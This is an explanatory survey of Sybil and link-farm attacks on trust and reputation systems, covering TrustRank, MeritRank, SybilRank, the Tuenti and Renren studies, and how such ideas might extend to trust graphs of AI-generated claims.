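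The text around a link can help identify false nodes when the pattern of links doesn't. Mishne and colleagues compare the words in a blog post with those in a comment and on the page the comment links to. A casino link under a gardening post stands out because the casino page uses such different words. They reported promising early results, and their method needs no labelled examples. However, a spammer can now use a language model to write a comment that fits the post, so the linked page is probably the better one to compare with the post.

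With seeds, a search engine can also remove an incoming link, recompute the scores, and see how much trust a site loses. In the example with one attack link, the farm would lose all its trust. Some honest sites also depend on a single link, but a person reviewing them would only need to check that link. Removing all the links from the same site together would catch the ten-comment attack in the same way.

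An expired domain can pass this test easily, because its links come from many independent sites whose owners had good reasons to make them. A search engine can detect it by looking for changes over time, such as a new registration followed by a new subject, while the old links stay the same. This requires keeping earlier copies of the site, since a single snapshot of the link graph shows only a domain with good links.

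## Limiting what false nodes can gain

Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing by making false nodes. In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no ranking rule can achieve this if it treats all nodes alike. Their theorem does not apply to rules that start from a seed, but most of these rules still let an attacker gain something from false nodes, so later work has tried to limit that gain.

### Copying the whole network

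Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric ranking rule is rank-sybilproof, except one that gives every node the same score. A rule is symmetric, as ordinary PageRank is, if a node's score depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the nodes doesn't change their scores. A rule is rank-sybilproof if no node can use false nodes to catch up with a node that outranked it.

Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches the proof, in which an attacker copies the network:

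1. Suppose an honest node V outranks the attacker, M.
2. M makes a false copy of every node except itself and copies the links too. If V links to W, the copy of V links to the copy of W. If V links to M, so does the copy of V. M links to the copies in the same way as it links to the originals.
3. The network now has two identical halves that meet at M. Swapping every node with its copy leaves the pattern of links unchanged.
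4. A symmetric rule must therefore give V and its copy the same score. M controls the copy, so M now owns a node that ranks level with V.

M can do this alone, because every new link starts at M or at a false node. If V was the top node in the network, its copy ties for first place.

An attacker rarely needs to copy so much. Loiseau (2016) notes in *Network Economics* that the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one node. In ordinary PageRank, a page that nobody links to scores (1−α)/N. If its owner adds a second page and the two link only to each other, the first page's score rises to about 1/N, nearly seven times as high when α is 0.85.

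### What a fixed starting node changes

An attacker can copy a seed's contents and links, but the copy is not a seed and receives no restarts. Step 4 of the proof then fails, because swapping the two halves would move the seed. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to TrustRank, EigenTrust, or any other rule that singles out some nodes as starting points, even if everyone sees the same scores.

Seed-based trust limits what false nodes can gain only if the attacker controls no seed and trust reaches false nodes only along paths from a seed. The propagation rule must also restrict what false nodes can do with the trust they receive. TrustRank does not meet this last condition, because a link farm can more than triple its target's score when α is 0.85.

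Maximum flow is better at limiting what false nodes can gain. It treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the rating, and scores a node by the largest flow that can reach it from the seed. False nodes don't widen the pipes that lead to the attacker, so none of them can score higher than the attacker already did. Loiseau calls such a rule value-sybilproof.

According to Loiseau, maximum flow is still not rank-sybilproof. An attacker can gain rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose 5 units can flow from the seed to M and 3 to V, and M's rating of V carries another 3. V scores 6 and M scores 5. If M withdraws its rating, V falls to 3 and M overtakes it.

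PathRank, which ranks nodes by their shortest path from the seed, is proof against false nodes in both senses. If V's shortest path runs through M, V already ranks below M, so M gains nothing by cutting V off. The drawback, as with other shortest-distance rules, is that further endorsements don't count.

Both definitions apply only to individual scores, not to the attacker's total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that an attacker can profit even if every false node scores below the attacker. Under maximum flow, a thousand false nodes can each score as much as the attacker, because the rule measures the flow to each node separately.

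### Advogato's shared flow

Levien's trust metric for Advogato, the free-software developers' site, avoids this problem by computing a single flow for the whole site, which all accounts have to share. Members certified one another, and the metric decided which accounts to accept:

1. Count the certificates on the shortest path from the seed to each account.
2. Give each account a capacity that shrinks with this distance.
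3. Let each account send one unit of flow to a common drain and pass the rest of its capacity, at most, to the accounts it has certified.
4. Find the largest total flow from the seed to the drain, and accept the accounts that send a unit to the drain.

Flow can reach false accounts only through honest members whom the attacker has fooled into certifying at least one. A fooled member with capacity c passes on at most c−1 units, and each accepted account uses up one unit. The number of false accounts accepted therefore can't exceed the sum of c−1 over all the fooled members, no matter how many accounts the attacker creates. The similar leakage bound for random walks depends on how much trust the attack links carry. This bound depends only on the fooled members' capacities, so further links from the same member may gain the attacker nothing.

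Suppose the capacities are 20, 5, 2 and 1.

| Steps from the seed to the fooled member | Capacity | False accounts accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed itself) | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that B, one step from the seed, has certified an honest member, D, and three false accounts, which certify a thousand more. B can pass on four units. The metric may accept D and three false accounts, or four false accounts and not D, since the total flow is the same. The limit on false accounts holds in both cases, but honest people who depend on a fooled member may be rejected.

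Advogato had three levels of certificate (Apprentice, Journeyer and Master) and ran the calculation once for each. Levien later judged that the metric had met its goals on the live site, but that good results required the site to work the way the calculation assumed. This is the designer's own verdict on a fairly small community, so it is limited evidence for larger sites where false accounts can earn money. The metric also limits only how many false accounts get in. It can't ensure that accepted members write well, and Advogato later added a second metric for rating members' diaries.

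### When false nodes can spend their trust

The owner of a link farm may care only about the target page's rank. In file sharing, every false peer with a good score is useful in itself, because the attacker can use it to download files until its score runs out and then discard it.

*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies systems in which peers do work for one another, such as uploading files, and a score tracks the work each peer has done minus the work it has received. The paper calls an attack strongly beneficial if it requires no work, or if the work gained per unit of work done can grow without limit. If that ratio stays below some fixed number, the attack is only weakly beneficial.

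They proved that a scoring rule allows a strongly beneficial attack if it meets four conditions:

- Peers who have neither done nor received any work don't affect other peers' scores.
- From any one peer's viewpoint, the names of the others make no difference.
- A single good report from a known peer can raise a stranger's score above the default.
- Peers can't gain by lying about work.

The proof replaces an honest stranger with a false one. Suppose J has done 10 units of work for I. An honest stranger, K, then does 10 units for J. J reports this to I, and I becomes willing to work for K. Now suppose J instead invents a peer, S, and makes the same report about S. I knows nothing else about K or S, so it has to treat them alike, and S receives work that nobody earned. When S has used up its score, J can invent another peer.

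Cheng and Friedman's theorem concerns rules that treat all nodes alike, so it does not apply here, where node i's viewpoint is a fixed starting point. The rule is still vulnerable because i cannot tell one stranger from another.

### What counts as the attacker's cost

In the 2011 proof, the attack consists only of inventing S, so it is treated as taking no work. Stannat and colleagues object that the attack works only because J first did 10 units of real work for I. If that work is counted and S receives 10 units, J gains one unit for each unit of work it did, so the attack is weakly beneficial at best. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them.

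The impossibility returns if J can reuse the same work. Stannat and colleagues add a condition they call parallel-report responsiveness, under which vouching for a new peer never lowers the scores of the peers J vouched for earlier. J can then invent a hundred peers that each receive 10 units, and gain 1,000 units for the original 10. The ratio grows without limit as J adds false peers. Stannat and colleagues derive a similar result for false peers that vouch for one another in a chain.

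Seuken and Parkes had already revised their own theorem along these lines in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), which counts the attacker's initial work as a cost. The strong form of the attack remains possible if a trusted peer can introduce any number of strangers and each of them then receives work. The practical advice from both revisions is therefore to make introductions use up the introducer's credit.

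The 2014 paper describes a rule that does this. J's introductions are backed by J's 10 units of work, and each unit that I does for someone J introduced reduces that backing by one. After 10 units, J's introductions have no effect until J does more work. But the rule doesn't reduce J's own score, so J can collect 10 units through false peers and then another 10 directly.

A stricter version also deducts the introduced peer's work from J's own score. J then gains nothing by inventing peers, but loses out by truthfully reporting what an honest newcomer has done. Seuken and Parkes prove that, under the first two conditions in the list, a rule can have at most two of the following:

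- Peers have no reason to misreport work.
- A trusted peer can introduce at least one stranger.
- False peers bring no free work.

Their 2011 paper instead tries requiring several introductions. The rule recalculates a peer's score with each possible group of up to K other peers left out, and keeps the lowest result. This rules out strongly beneficial attacks with K or fewer false peers, if a peer's influence on other scores depends on how much work it has done. With 1,000 peers and K = 2, a direct calculation would consider about 500,000 groups. The rule also hurts honest strangers, because if peers meet at random, the chance that a stranger has K reports falls exponentially as K rises.

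### Three shapes of attack

If attackers will always gain something, designers can still try to keep that gain below a fixed multiple of what the attackers earned honestly. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls this Sybil tolerance. It tests three ways of arranging false nodes, each exploiting a different scoring rule.

In a cycle, the attacker and a false node link to each other. Personalised PageRank uses a random walk that restarts at one person's chosen node, and it counts every visit to a node, so a walk that goes back and forth between the attacker and the false node raises both scores.

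Personalised hitting time counts only whether the walk reaches a node before the walk ends, so repeated visits don't raise the node's score. An attacker can respond by linking false nodes in a chain, so that each one the walk reaches earns some credit.

In the third shape, the attacker links directly to each of a set of parallel copies. Under maximum flow, each copy can score as much as the attacker.

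The table compares the total score of the attacker and the false nodes. Here h is the chance that a walk reaches the attacker, and f is the flow that reaches the attacker. The walk continues at each step with probability α = 0.6, the setting Nasrulin and colleagues use in most of their tests. (They write α for the chance that the walk ends, so their 0.4 is 0.6 here.)

| False nodes | Personalised PageRank (visits) | Hitting time | Maximum flow |
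|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0h | 1.0h | 1f |
| One, in a cycle | 2.5h | 1.6h | 2f |
| 50 in a chain | 2.5h | 2.5h | 51f |
| 50 parallel copies | 1.6h | 1.6h | 51f |

Parallel copies gain little under random walks because they split the attacker's outgoing trust. Maximum flow doesn't split it, so chains and parallel copies exploit it equally well. With either random walk, the false nodes' total can't exceed α/(1−α) times h, which is 1.5h here.

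Limiting scores does not always limit an attacker's profit. Stannat and colleagues note that a cycle can bring an attacker unlimited work from other peers even though personalised PageRank scores can never exceed 1. For example, if peers always serve whoever has the highest score, a small increase can be enough for the attacker to be served every time.

### MeritRank's decay rules

MeritRank modifies an existing scoring rule to reduce what false nodes can gain from it. It first divides each rating a person gives by the sum of that person's ratings, as EigenTrust does, so that parallel copies split a fixed amount of trust. It then applies up to three kinds of decay.

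Transitivity decay is the damping that TrustRank and EigenTrust already use. It limits the gain from long chains.

Connectivity decay penalises nodes that depend on a single intermediary. MeritRank multiplies a node's score by 1−β if the share of walks that reach it through the same intermediary meets a threshold. False nodes behind one attack link depend on the attacker's first node, so they all lose half their score when β is 0.5. To avoid the penalty, a false node needs links from separate parts of the honest network, and the attacker has to fool more people to get them.

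Epoch decay makes old ratings count for less by reducing either the scores or the link weights by a fraction γ in each period. It is meant to stop an attacker from continuing to benefit from a few old attack links, as the buyer of an expired domain does.

### The MakerDAO experiment

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation whose members vote on how to run it. The data cover 24 June 2019 to 26 May 2022, divided into weeks. By the end, the network had 2,057 users and 35,853 links. A link's weight reflected how much one user had valued another's contributions, with a like on a post counting as four units. In the simulation, users shared a reward in proportion to their scores.

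Each week, trust started in equal shares from the ten users with the highest reputation. The attacker was chosen at random from these ten and repeated the attack every week after week 20. This is a severe test because the attacker is one of the sources of trust. As with PowerTrust, an attacker can become a starting point when starting points are chosen by score.

Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain under all three scoring rules, and the two random walks were more resistant to the attacks than maximum flow. Connectivity decay reduced the gain further. The paper states that a β of 0 removes the gain entirely, but under its formula a β of 0 has no effect. Only a β of 1 would reduce the penalised scores to zero.

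Epoch decay helped the attacker. With the other two settings held at α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the attacker gained least when γ was 0 and more as γ rose, whether the decay applied to scores or to links. Nasrulin and colleagues explain that decay gives more weight to new ratings, and an attacker can add new false nodes every week.

Score decay can greatly increase a recent attacker's share of the total. Suppose an honest member has earned 10 units a week for 110 weeks, and an attacker has earned 10 a week for the last ten. Without decay, they have 1,100 and 100 units, so the attacker has 8% of the total. If scores halve each week before the new units are added, both have about 20 units, and the attacker's share is 50%.

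Time decay can still help against an attacker who relies on old links and can't get new ones, a case this experiment didn't test.

Nasrulin and colleagues prefer connectivity decay because it changed users' scores less, on average, than transitivity decay did. This average is a limited measure of harm to honest users because it treats the scores without decay as correct and can hide large losses among users with only one endorser.

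### The cost to honest newcomers

An honest newcomer with one endorser looks the same in the network as a false node with one attack link, so a rule that uses only the links must reduce trust in both by the same amount.

The next table shows this for hitting time. The middle column gives the most a chain of false nodes can collect, as a multiple of the attacker's own score. The last column gives an honest newcomer's score as a multiple of the endorser's score, assuming the endorser has endorsed nobody else and connectivity decay applies to the newcomer but not the endorser.

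| Setting | False nodes' total, at most | Honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.85, no connectivity decay | 5.67 | 0.85 |
| α = 0.6, no connectivity decay | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| α = 0.6, β = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the third cuts the false nodes' gain by 87% and the newcomer's score by 65%. Lowering α to 0.6 offers the better trade-off, since it cuts the gain by 74% and the newcomer's score by 29%. After that, β reduces both by the same proportion. A β of 1 excludes the false nodes and every newcomer with a single endorser.

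Flow limits involve a similar trade-off. *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* (Otte, 2016) presents NetFlow, which uses maximum flow to limit the profit from false peers, and tests it on data from the file-sharing network Tribler. Stannat and colleagues consider NetFlow ineffective at distinguishing peers who contribute from those who only download.

Complete protection against false nodes can prevent a system from starting. Stokkink considered reputation systems without a central authority, in which everyone begins with no reputation and earns it by working for others. In the strictest attack-proof version, where work happens one step at a time, nobody can do any work. One solution is to give some well-known identities credit at the start, as TrustRank and EigenTrust do with their seeds.

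Another option is to limit the harm that each malicious user can do. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proposes a protocol that does this while letting honest users interact reliably. Such a limit is most useful when identities are hard to obtain, because an attacker with a thousand accounts may be able to do a thousand times the harm.

The number of independent endorsers to require depends on what a newly trusted account can do. If it can immediately collect money, requiring two or three is probably worth the delay for honest newcomers. If it can only post comments that a moderator can delete, one may be enough.

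## Finding fake accounts from a set of verified users

Operators of social networks can also start from a few verified accounts, but they usually want the bottom of the ranking, which gives moderators a list of probable fakes to inspect. Unlike a web link, a friendship needs the consent of both sides, so a fake account can't link to a real user on its own, and trust can safely move in either direction along a link.

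Fake accounts can befriend one another freely, like the pages of a link farm, but each attack link requires a real person to accept a fake as a friend. The number of attack links therefore need not grow with the number of fakes. Real and fake accounts thus form two regions with few links between them. Yu, in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, points out that the two regions may look exactly alike, so a program also needs a user known to be real to tell which region is the real one.

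Suppose real users have a million friendships with each other and 10,000 with fake accounts. A random walk starts at a real user, chosen with probability proportional to their number of friends, and moves to a random friend at each step. Real users have 2.01 million friendships if each is counted once for every real user in it, and 10,000 of these are with fakes, so the chance of crossing from a real user to a fake is at most 0.5% per step. After 15 steps, the walk has at most a 7.5% chance of having reached a fake, however many fakes there are.

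### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

Yu and others turned this idea into a test in SybilGuard (2006) and improved it in SybilLimit (2008). Both let users judge one another without a central computer. In SybilGuard, a user and the account being tested each take a random walk, and the user accepts the account if the walks meet.

SybilLimit checks an account by taking many short random walks from it and from a verified user, then comparing the last link of each walk. *SoK*, a 2013 survey by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, explains why this works. In a network with a million links, SybilLimit takes about 1,000 walks from each of the two accounts. If the walks are long enough to end on a random link, the two sets share a final link about 63% of the time, and refinements bring this close to certainty. A fake account's walks mostly end among other fakes, where the verified user's walks seldom go.

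SybilLimit still accepts some fakes, up to a number proportional to log n for each attack link, where n is the number of real users. No method of this kind can reject them all. Yu notes that if an attacker adds only a few fakes per attack link, the network looks the same as one with no fakes.

### SybilRank step by step

SybilRank (2012) assumes that the company running the network can see all of it. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe a procedure that amounts to six steps:

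1. Divide the network into communities, which are groups with many friendships inside and few outside.
2. Check a few random accounts in each large community by hand. Those that pass are the seeds.
3. Divide a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds.
4. In each round, have every account pass on all its trust, in equal parts, to its friends. Stop after about log n rounds, where n is now the number of accounts.
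5. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends.
6. Sort the accounts by the result and inspect them from the bottom up.

In the notation used for TrustRank, the trust after w rounds is T^w d, so SybilRank counts only paths of exactly w links and has no restarts. Cao and colleagues left restarts out because restarts favour accounts near the seeds, including any fakes there. In their simulation of a network with 10,000 real users and 10,000 attack links, EigenTrust gave more than 9,400 of the real users so little trust per friend that they looked the same as the fakes.

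Because step 5 divides an account's trust by its number of friends, the account's score is the average of its friends' scores in the previous round. Each friend u has ω(u) friends and passes on t(u)/ω(u), which is u's own score in that round. The account adds up these amounts and divides by its number of friends. Its score therefore depends on how high its friends' scores are, not on how many friends it has. Fakes that mostly befriend one another keep each other's scores low.

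### Why it has to stop early

Repeated averaging eventually removes all differences. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with an example network of five real users, two of them seeds, and four fake accounts, with one attack link between the groups. They start with 648 units of trust to avoid fractions.

| Account | Friends | Trust per friend after 4 rounds | Trust per friend in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
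| First seed | 3 | 43.7 | 27 |
| Second seed | 2 | 46.5 | 27 |
| Real user | 3 | 48 | 27 |
| Real user | 2 | 46 | 27 |
| Real user with the attack link | 3 | 30 | 27 |
| Fake with the attack link | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| Fake | 3 | 5.3 | 27 |
| Fake | 3 | 5.3 | 27 |
| Fake | 2 | 6 | 27 |

After four rounds, every real user ranks above every fake, and the fakes hold 15% of the trust. In the long run, their share rises to 46%, and the ranking no longer distinguishes real users from fakes.

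The number of rounds should be large enough to even out the scores of real users, but small enough that little trust leaks to the fakes. For n = 11 million accounts, log n is about 16 using the natural logarithm, or 23 using base 2. Cao and colleagues prove that if attack links are placed at random and trust spreads quickly among real users, the number of fakes that outrank real users is at most proportional to log n for each attack link.

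Many fakes can still go undetected. In a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook users, 5,000 fakes and 1,500 attack links, a random real user outranked a random fake only 70% of the time. SybilRank did better than the methods it was compared with, but it also lost accuracy when the attacker placed links very close to a seed.

### The trial at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the August 2011 friendship network of Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. The network had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion links, and Tuenti had 14 full-time employees looking for fake accounts. The researchers found 25 communities with more than 100,000 accounts each. They report inspecting four accounts in each community, about 100 in total, or roughly one for every 110,000 accounts on the network.

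They then inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, followed by a random 100 from each block of 50,000 among the lowest million.

| Accounts | Share that were fake |
|---|---|
| Lowest 2,000, all inspected | 100% |
| Lowest 50,000, from a sample | almost 100% |
| Lowest 200,000, from samples | about 90% |
| Next blocks up, from samples | about 50%, then about 10% |
| Accounts that users had reported | about 5% |

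The 90% figure comes from inspecting 400 accounts, enough to estimate the true share to within a few percentage points. At Tuenti's fastest checking rate of 350 accounts an hour, moderators would need about 570 hours to check the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts and find 180,000 fakes. Finding that many fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

This is strong evidence that SybilRank saves moderators time, though the comparison with reports is a little unfair. People also report real users who behave badly, and someone has to look at those reports anyway.

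The trial provides less evidence about how many fakes SybilRank misses. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential. Cao and colleagues also excluded very recent accounts, because a new user with few friends looks like a fake. They removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some of those were well-maintained fakes. The sharp fall in the share of fakes above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts suggests that the remaining fakes had made friends with real people.

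### Real users outside the seed's community

Two years before SybilRank, *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) examined what such methods detect. It compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp (which uses flow limits) by turning each method's verdicts into a ranking. On an artificial network with two communities of 256 users each, all four methods ranked nearly the same 256 accounts first, namely the community of the trusted user who did the judging. They agreed very little on the order within either community.

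The methods find the community around the trusted user, so they can mistake real people in other communities for fakes. To measure the effect, Viswanath and colleagues rewired a network of 512 users step by step, keeping the number of links the same while making the two halves more separate. At each step, they attached 256 fakes through 40 attack links. As the halves separated, the accuracy of all four methods fell almost to chance. Across eight real networks, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of community structure was −0.81.

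An attacker who knows the network can make this worse by linking fakes to users close to the trusted user. With fakes linked this way on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the methods ranked fakes above real users more often than not.

SybilRank places seeds in every large community, in direct response to criticism of methods that start from one trusted user. This is similar to spreading TrustRank's seeds across topics. Cao and colleagues tested the approach on five artificial communities of 2,000 users each, four of which were connected to one another only through the fifth. Placing ten seeds in each community gave better results than placing 50 in the central one, both for SybilRank and for two other methods.

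Alvisi and colleagues find these results encouraging but warn that more seeds bring a risk, because a seed may be a real person who is connected to fake accounts. Trust from that seed reaches the fakes almost immediately, and the attacker controls how it spreads among them. A few such seeds could lift a group of fakes to the top of the ranking, and nobody has proved a limit on the damage.

### How long the walks need to be

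SybilLimit's guarantee also depends on the mixing time of the real users' network, which is the number of steps after which a walker's position hardly depends on its starting point. SybilLimit assumes that the mixing time grows only with log n, and its experiments used walks of 10 or 15 steps.

*Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, by Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, reports much longer times. To come within 0.1 of the long-run pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1, a walk needs at least 100 to 400 steps on Facebook, YouTube and DBLP (a network of computer science co-authors). On the blogging site LiveJournal, it needs 1,500 to 2,500.

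Longer walks are more likely to reach fakes. In the earlier example with 10,000 attack links, the upper limit on that chance rises from 7.5% at 15 steps to 50% at 100. Shorter walks miss real people in remote parts of the network.

SybilLimit worked in its designers' experiments partly because they first removed users with few friends. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, the walks mixed faster, but the network shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, so about three quarters of its real members would have been shut out before the test began.

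Their figures describe the worst starting point, and walks from most users mix faster. In most of the networks, though, walks from the majority of users took more than 10 or 15 steps to mix.

SybilRank needs a weaker condition, that random walks mix faster among real users than in the whole network including fakes. Cao and colleagues checked this in Tuenti's 25 large communities. Walks from random users mostly mixed in fewer than 100 steps, while walks from known fakes took much longer. However, SybilRank had already caught these fakes, and it catches fakes with weak connections to everyone else, so the test can't show whether the fakes it missed were equally isolated.

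### Fakes with real friends at Renren

The most damaging evidence comes from Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned. Most had no links to other fakes at all. (The paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and 80% in another.)

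Even when fakes connected with each other, every connected group had more attack links, which are links to real users, than internal ones. The largest group had 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack links, or about 155 per fake.

The links between fake accounts seem to have been accidental. The fakes had made them at random points among their other friendships, whereas an attacker who wanted a new account to look established would have made them first. Software for running fake accounts looks for popular users to befriend, which can include successful fakes, and fakes accept nearly every request they receive.

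Real users accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. The fakes still gained many friends because they sent so many requests, often with a photo of an attractive young person.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on a Facebook network. Across the five methods they tested, including SybilLimit and SybilGuard, a random real user outranked a random fake only 34% to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance. They did not test SybilRank, but its averaging rule implies the same weakness. If all of a fake's friends are real, its score is the average of real users' scores, so it ranks like an ordinary user.

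Cao and colleagues reply that Tuenti was different because new members needed an invitation, so every fake had at least one link to its inviter. They also found that Tuenti's fakes were densely connected to one another. This may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also found their fakes in different ways. Renren had caught most of its fakes through methods such as spam filters and user reports, which work whether or not fakes befriend each other. The Tuenti fakes came from the bottom of a ranking that places isolated groups low. Both networks may have contained some fakes that befriended each other and some that didn't.

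### Replies that add other signals

Yang and colleagues built a detector for Renren from behaviour that the company could see. It flagged an account if all three of these held:

- The account sent more than 20 friend requests in a set period.
- Other users accepted fewer than half of its requests.
- Fewer than 1% of the possible friendships among its friends existed. Real people's friends often know each other, but a fake's friends are mostly strangers.

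On 1,000 fakes and 1,000 normal accounts, these rules caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal accounts. Renren used an adjustable version to ban about 100,000 accounts between August 2010 and February 2011.

An attacker can get around the second rule by having fakes accept each other's requests. Alvisi and colleagues argue that this would be useful, because it pushes fakes back into the clusters that random walks can detect. Suppose real users accept 10% of a fake's requests. Ten requests then bring one friend and nine refusals, and the fake needs eight more acceptances from other fakes to reach 50%. (Their own, slightly looser calculation gives seven.)

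The argument is much weaker at the 26% acceptance rate measured on Renren. At that rate, a fake account needs fewer than two acceptances from other fakes for each real friend, and it needs none if the rate is 50%.

Alvisi and colleagues also propose giving each user a list of trustworthy accounts from their own community, a more modest aim than sorting everyone into real and fake. The method runs a random walk with restarts at that user and divides each account's score by its number of friends. Restarts are rare, with α at 0.999 in their tests. The method could handle several times as many attack links as SybilLimit, and it comes with a proof that nearly everyone in a tight community with few outside links gets a good list. But it was one of the five methods that failed against the Renren attack, at 37%.

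Another approach is to estimate which links are attack links. *Integro* first predicts from users' activity which real people are likely to befriend fakes. It gives those people's links much less weight, then runs a modified random walk from a known real account. Boshmaf (2016) reports that this was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. The gain can't have been tenfold at the bottom of a ranking like the one from 2011, where almost every account was fake. It presumably came from higher up, where fakes had real friends and SybilRank did badly.

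*Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, a method for detecting new fake accounts on Facebook. It uses whom a new user sends friend requests to and how those people respond, since people respond differently to fake and real users. After only a few requests, it ranked a random real user above a random fake one more than 90% of the time. SybilEdge can therefore cover very recent accounts, which SybilRank had to leave out.

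### Accounts run by language models

The Tuenti and Renren figures date from 2011, before language models could run accounts. A model can now chat with someone for weeks before sending a friend request, at little cost to the attacker. If this raised the acceptance rate from 26% to 50%, Renren's second rule would stop working even without help from other fakes. If the model also approached friends of its existing friends, the third rule would weaken too. SybilRank would do no better, because each new real friend moves a fake's score closer to the average real user's.

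A system can limit attack links by counting only links that are hard to make online. In Yu's original design, a link required two people who trusted each other to exchange a secret key outside the system. Proof-of-personhood networks, which try to establish that each account belongs to a different real person, can similarly require members to meet before they vouch for each other. This prevents a language model from joining by itself, but its owner can still pay someone to attend the meeting.

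Networks of people who really know each other tend to mix slowly, meaning that a random walk takes many steps before its position no longer depends much on where it started. Mohaisen and colleagues found that walks on networks of physicists who had written papers together needed 200 to 400 steps, though the largest network had only 11,204 members. A proof-of-personhood network that relied on random walks would therefore need verified seeds in each of its communities, or it could reject whole groups of real people whom few outsiders had met.

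## Building a trust graph of AI claims

To gain trust, a spam page needs a link from someone else's page, and a fake account needs a real person to accept it. A false claim from an AI model may not need any outside support, because the model can write thousands of statements and mark which ones support which, far faster than people can check the statements or the links between them.

A claim graph is a network of statements in which links show that one statement supports or contradicts another. If people have checked a few of the statements, the TrustRank equation can spread trust from those to the rest. But TrustRank works on the web because links from good pages are hard to get and seldom lead to bad pages, and neither is safe to assume for claims. Most of the mapping from pages to claims is extrapolated from the web results, and existing studies support only parts of it.

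### What to use as a node

A node could be a claim, a whole answer, a source or a model. Large nodes are easier to manage, but they mix true statements with false ones. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from running PageRank on document collections in which an attacker had planted false documents. Some honest documents ended up linked to planted ones, largely because the planted documents also contained true facts. With single claims as nodes, the scores separated clean material from malicious material well, but it was hard to turn the many claim scores back into document scores.

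A model is an even coarser node. If a model is usually right about arithmetic, a single score for the model would also raise trust in its mistakes about law. Claims therefore seem the best choice of node, provided each one records the model and source it came from.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) defines a claim as the assertion of a proposition and lets its size vary by subject. A workable rule is to split a statement until a checker can give each part a single verdict, so "the drug is safe and cheap" becomes two claims. Splitting more finely creates more nodes to connect. *ClaimTrust* (Qian, Li and Wang, 2025) found 965 supporting or contradicting relationships among 2,173 claims from news articles. If each relationship joins two claims, at least 243 claims had no relationships, so trust could not reach them.

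### What a link means

The strictest kind of support is entailment, where the second claim must be true if the first is. A proof step checked by a computer is an example. True premises can't entail a false conclusion, so the isolation of good from bad, which is only approximate on the web, is exact here, and trust need not fall with distance from the seeds. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one, because the proof checker tests only the formal version.

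Proofs also fit the TrustRank equation badly in other ways. The equation splits a node's trust among its outgoing links, but having a hundred corollaries doesn't make a theorem less certain. It also adds up the trust from incoming links, as if each were a separate reason to believe the claim. Suppose a model generates this argument: a bank insures all its loans, loan 12 is one of them, so loan 12 is insured. The conclusion needs both premises, but the equation gives it some trust even if a person has checked only that the loan belongs to the bank. When a conclusion needs all its premises, the lowest premise score is a better guide than the sum.

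Most links will be looser than this, meaning only that one claim makes another more likely. True claims often appear in support of false ones. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise in the same months, and someone could cite that as evidence that ice cream causes drowning. A persuasive false argument usually starts from premises that readers already accept. Approximate isolation is therefore doubtful for loose support, and anyone building a claim graph should measure it by sampling links from checked claims.

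Consistency is weaker still. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) has a language model rate how consistent two propositions are, from 0 to 10, ignoring whether either is true. The ratings help find conflicts, but consistent propositions don't necessarily support each other. For example, "the suspect was in Paris" is consistent with "the suspect wore a red coat" but gives no reason to believe it. Consistency is also symmetric, so a graph that treated it as support would let trust flow in both directions between every consistent pair.

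An unchecked claim is false if it strictly contradicts a claim that has been checked and found true. When two unchecked claims contradict each other, we know only that at least one is false. Jia and colleagues leave out negative links because an attacker could use them to push down legitimate documents.

Trust also has to flow from premise to conclusion, since a claim doesn't become true because many people build on it. *"PageRank" for Argument Relevance* (Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour, 2017) uses the opposite direction, raising a conclusion's score when other arguments use it as a premise. This suits the paper's aim of finding arguments that matter to a debate.

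### Who draws the links

Wachsmuth and colleagues' method relies on authors being unable to control who reuses their conclusions, just as PageRank relies on page owners being unable to control who links to their pages. This condition fails if the same model generates both the claims and the support links between them. Attack links then take no effort to create. If the model mistakenly labels F as following from a checked claim V, V's trust flows to F, even without any intent to deceive. The limit that leakage places on a link farm's trust offers little protection here, because the model can direct almost all of the seeds' trust to whichever claims it links.

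To counter manipulation, Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest leaving out links between arguments on the same web page. For AI claims, this would mean ignoring links drawn by the model that made the claims. That would discard most of the reasoning in an answer, so it may be better to treat those links as proposals and have someone else confirm them.

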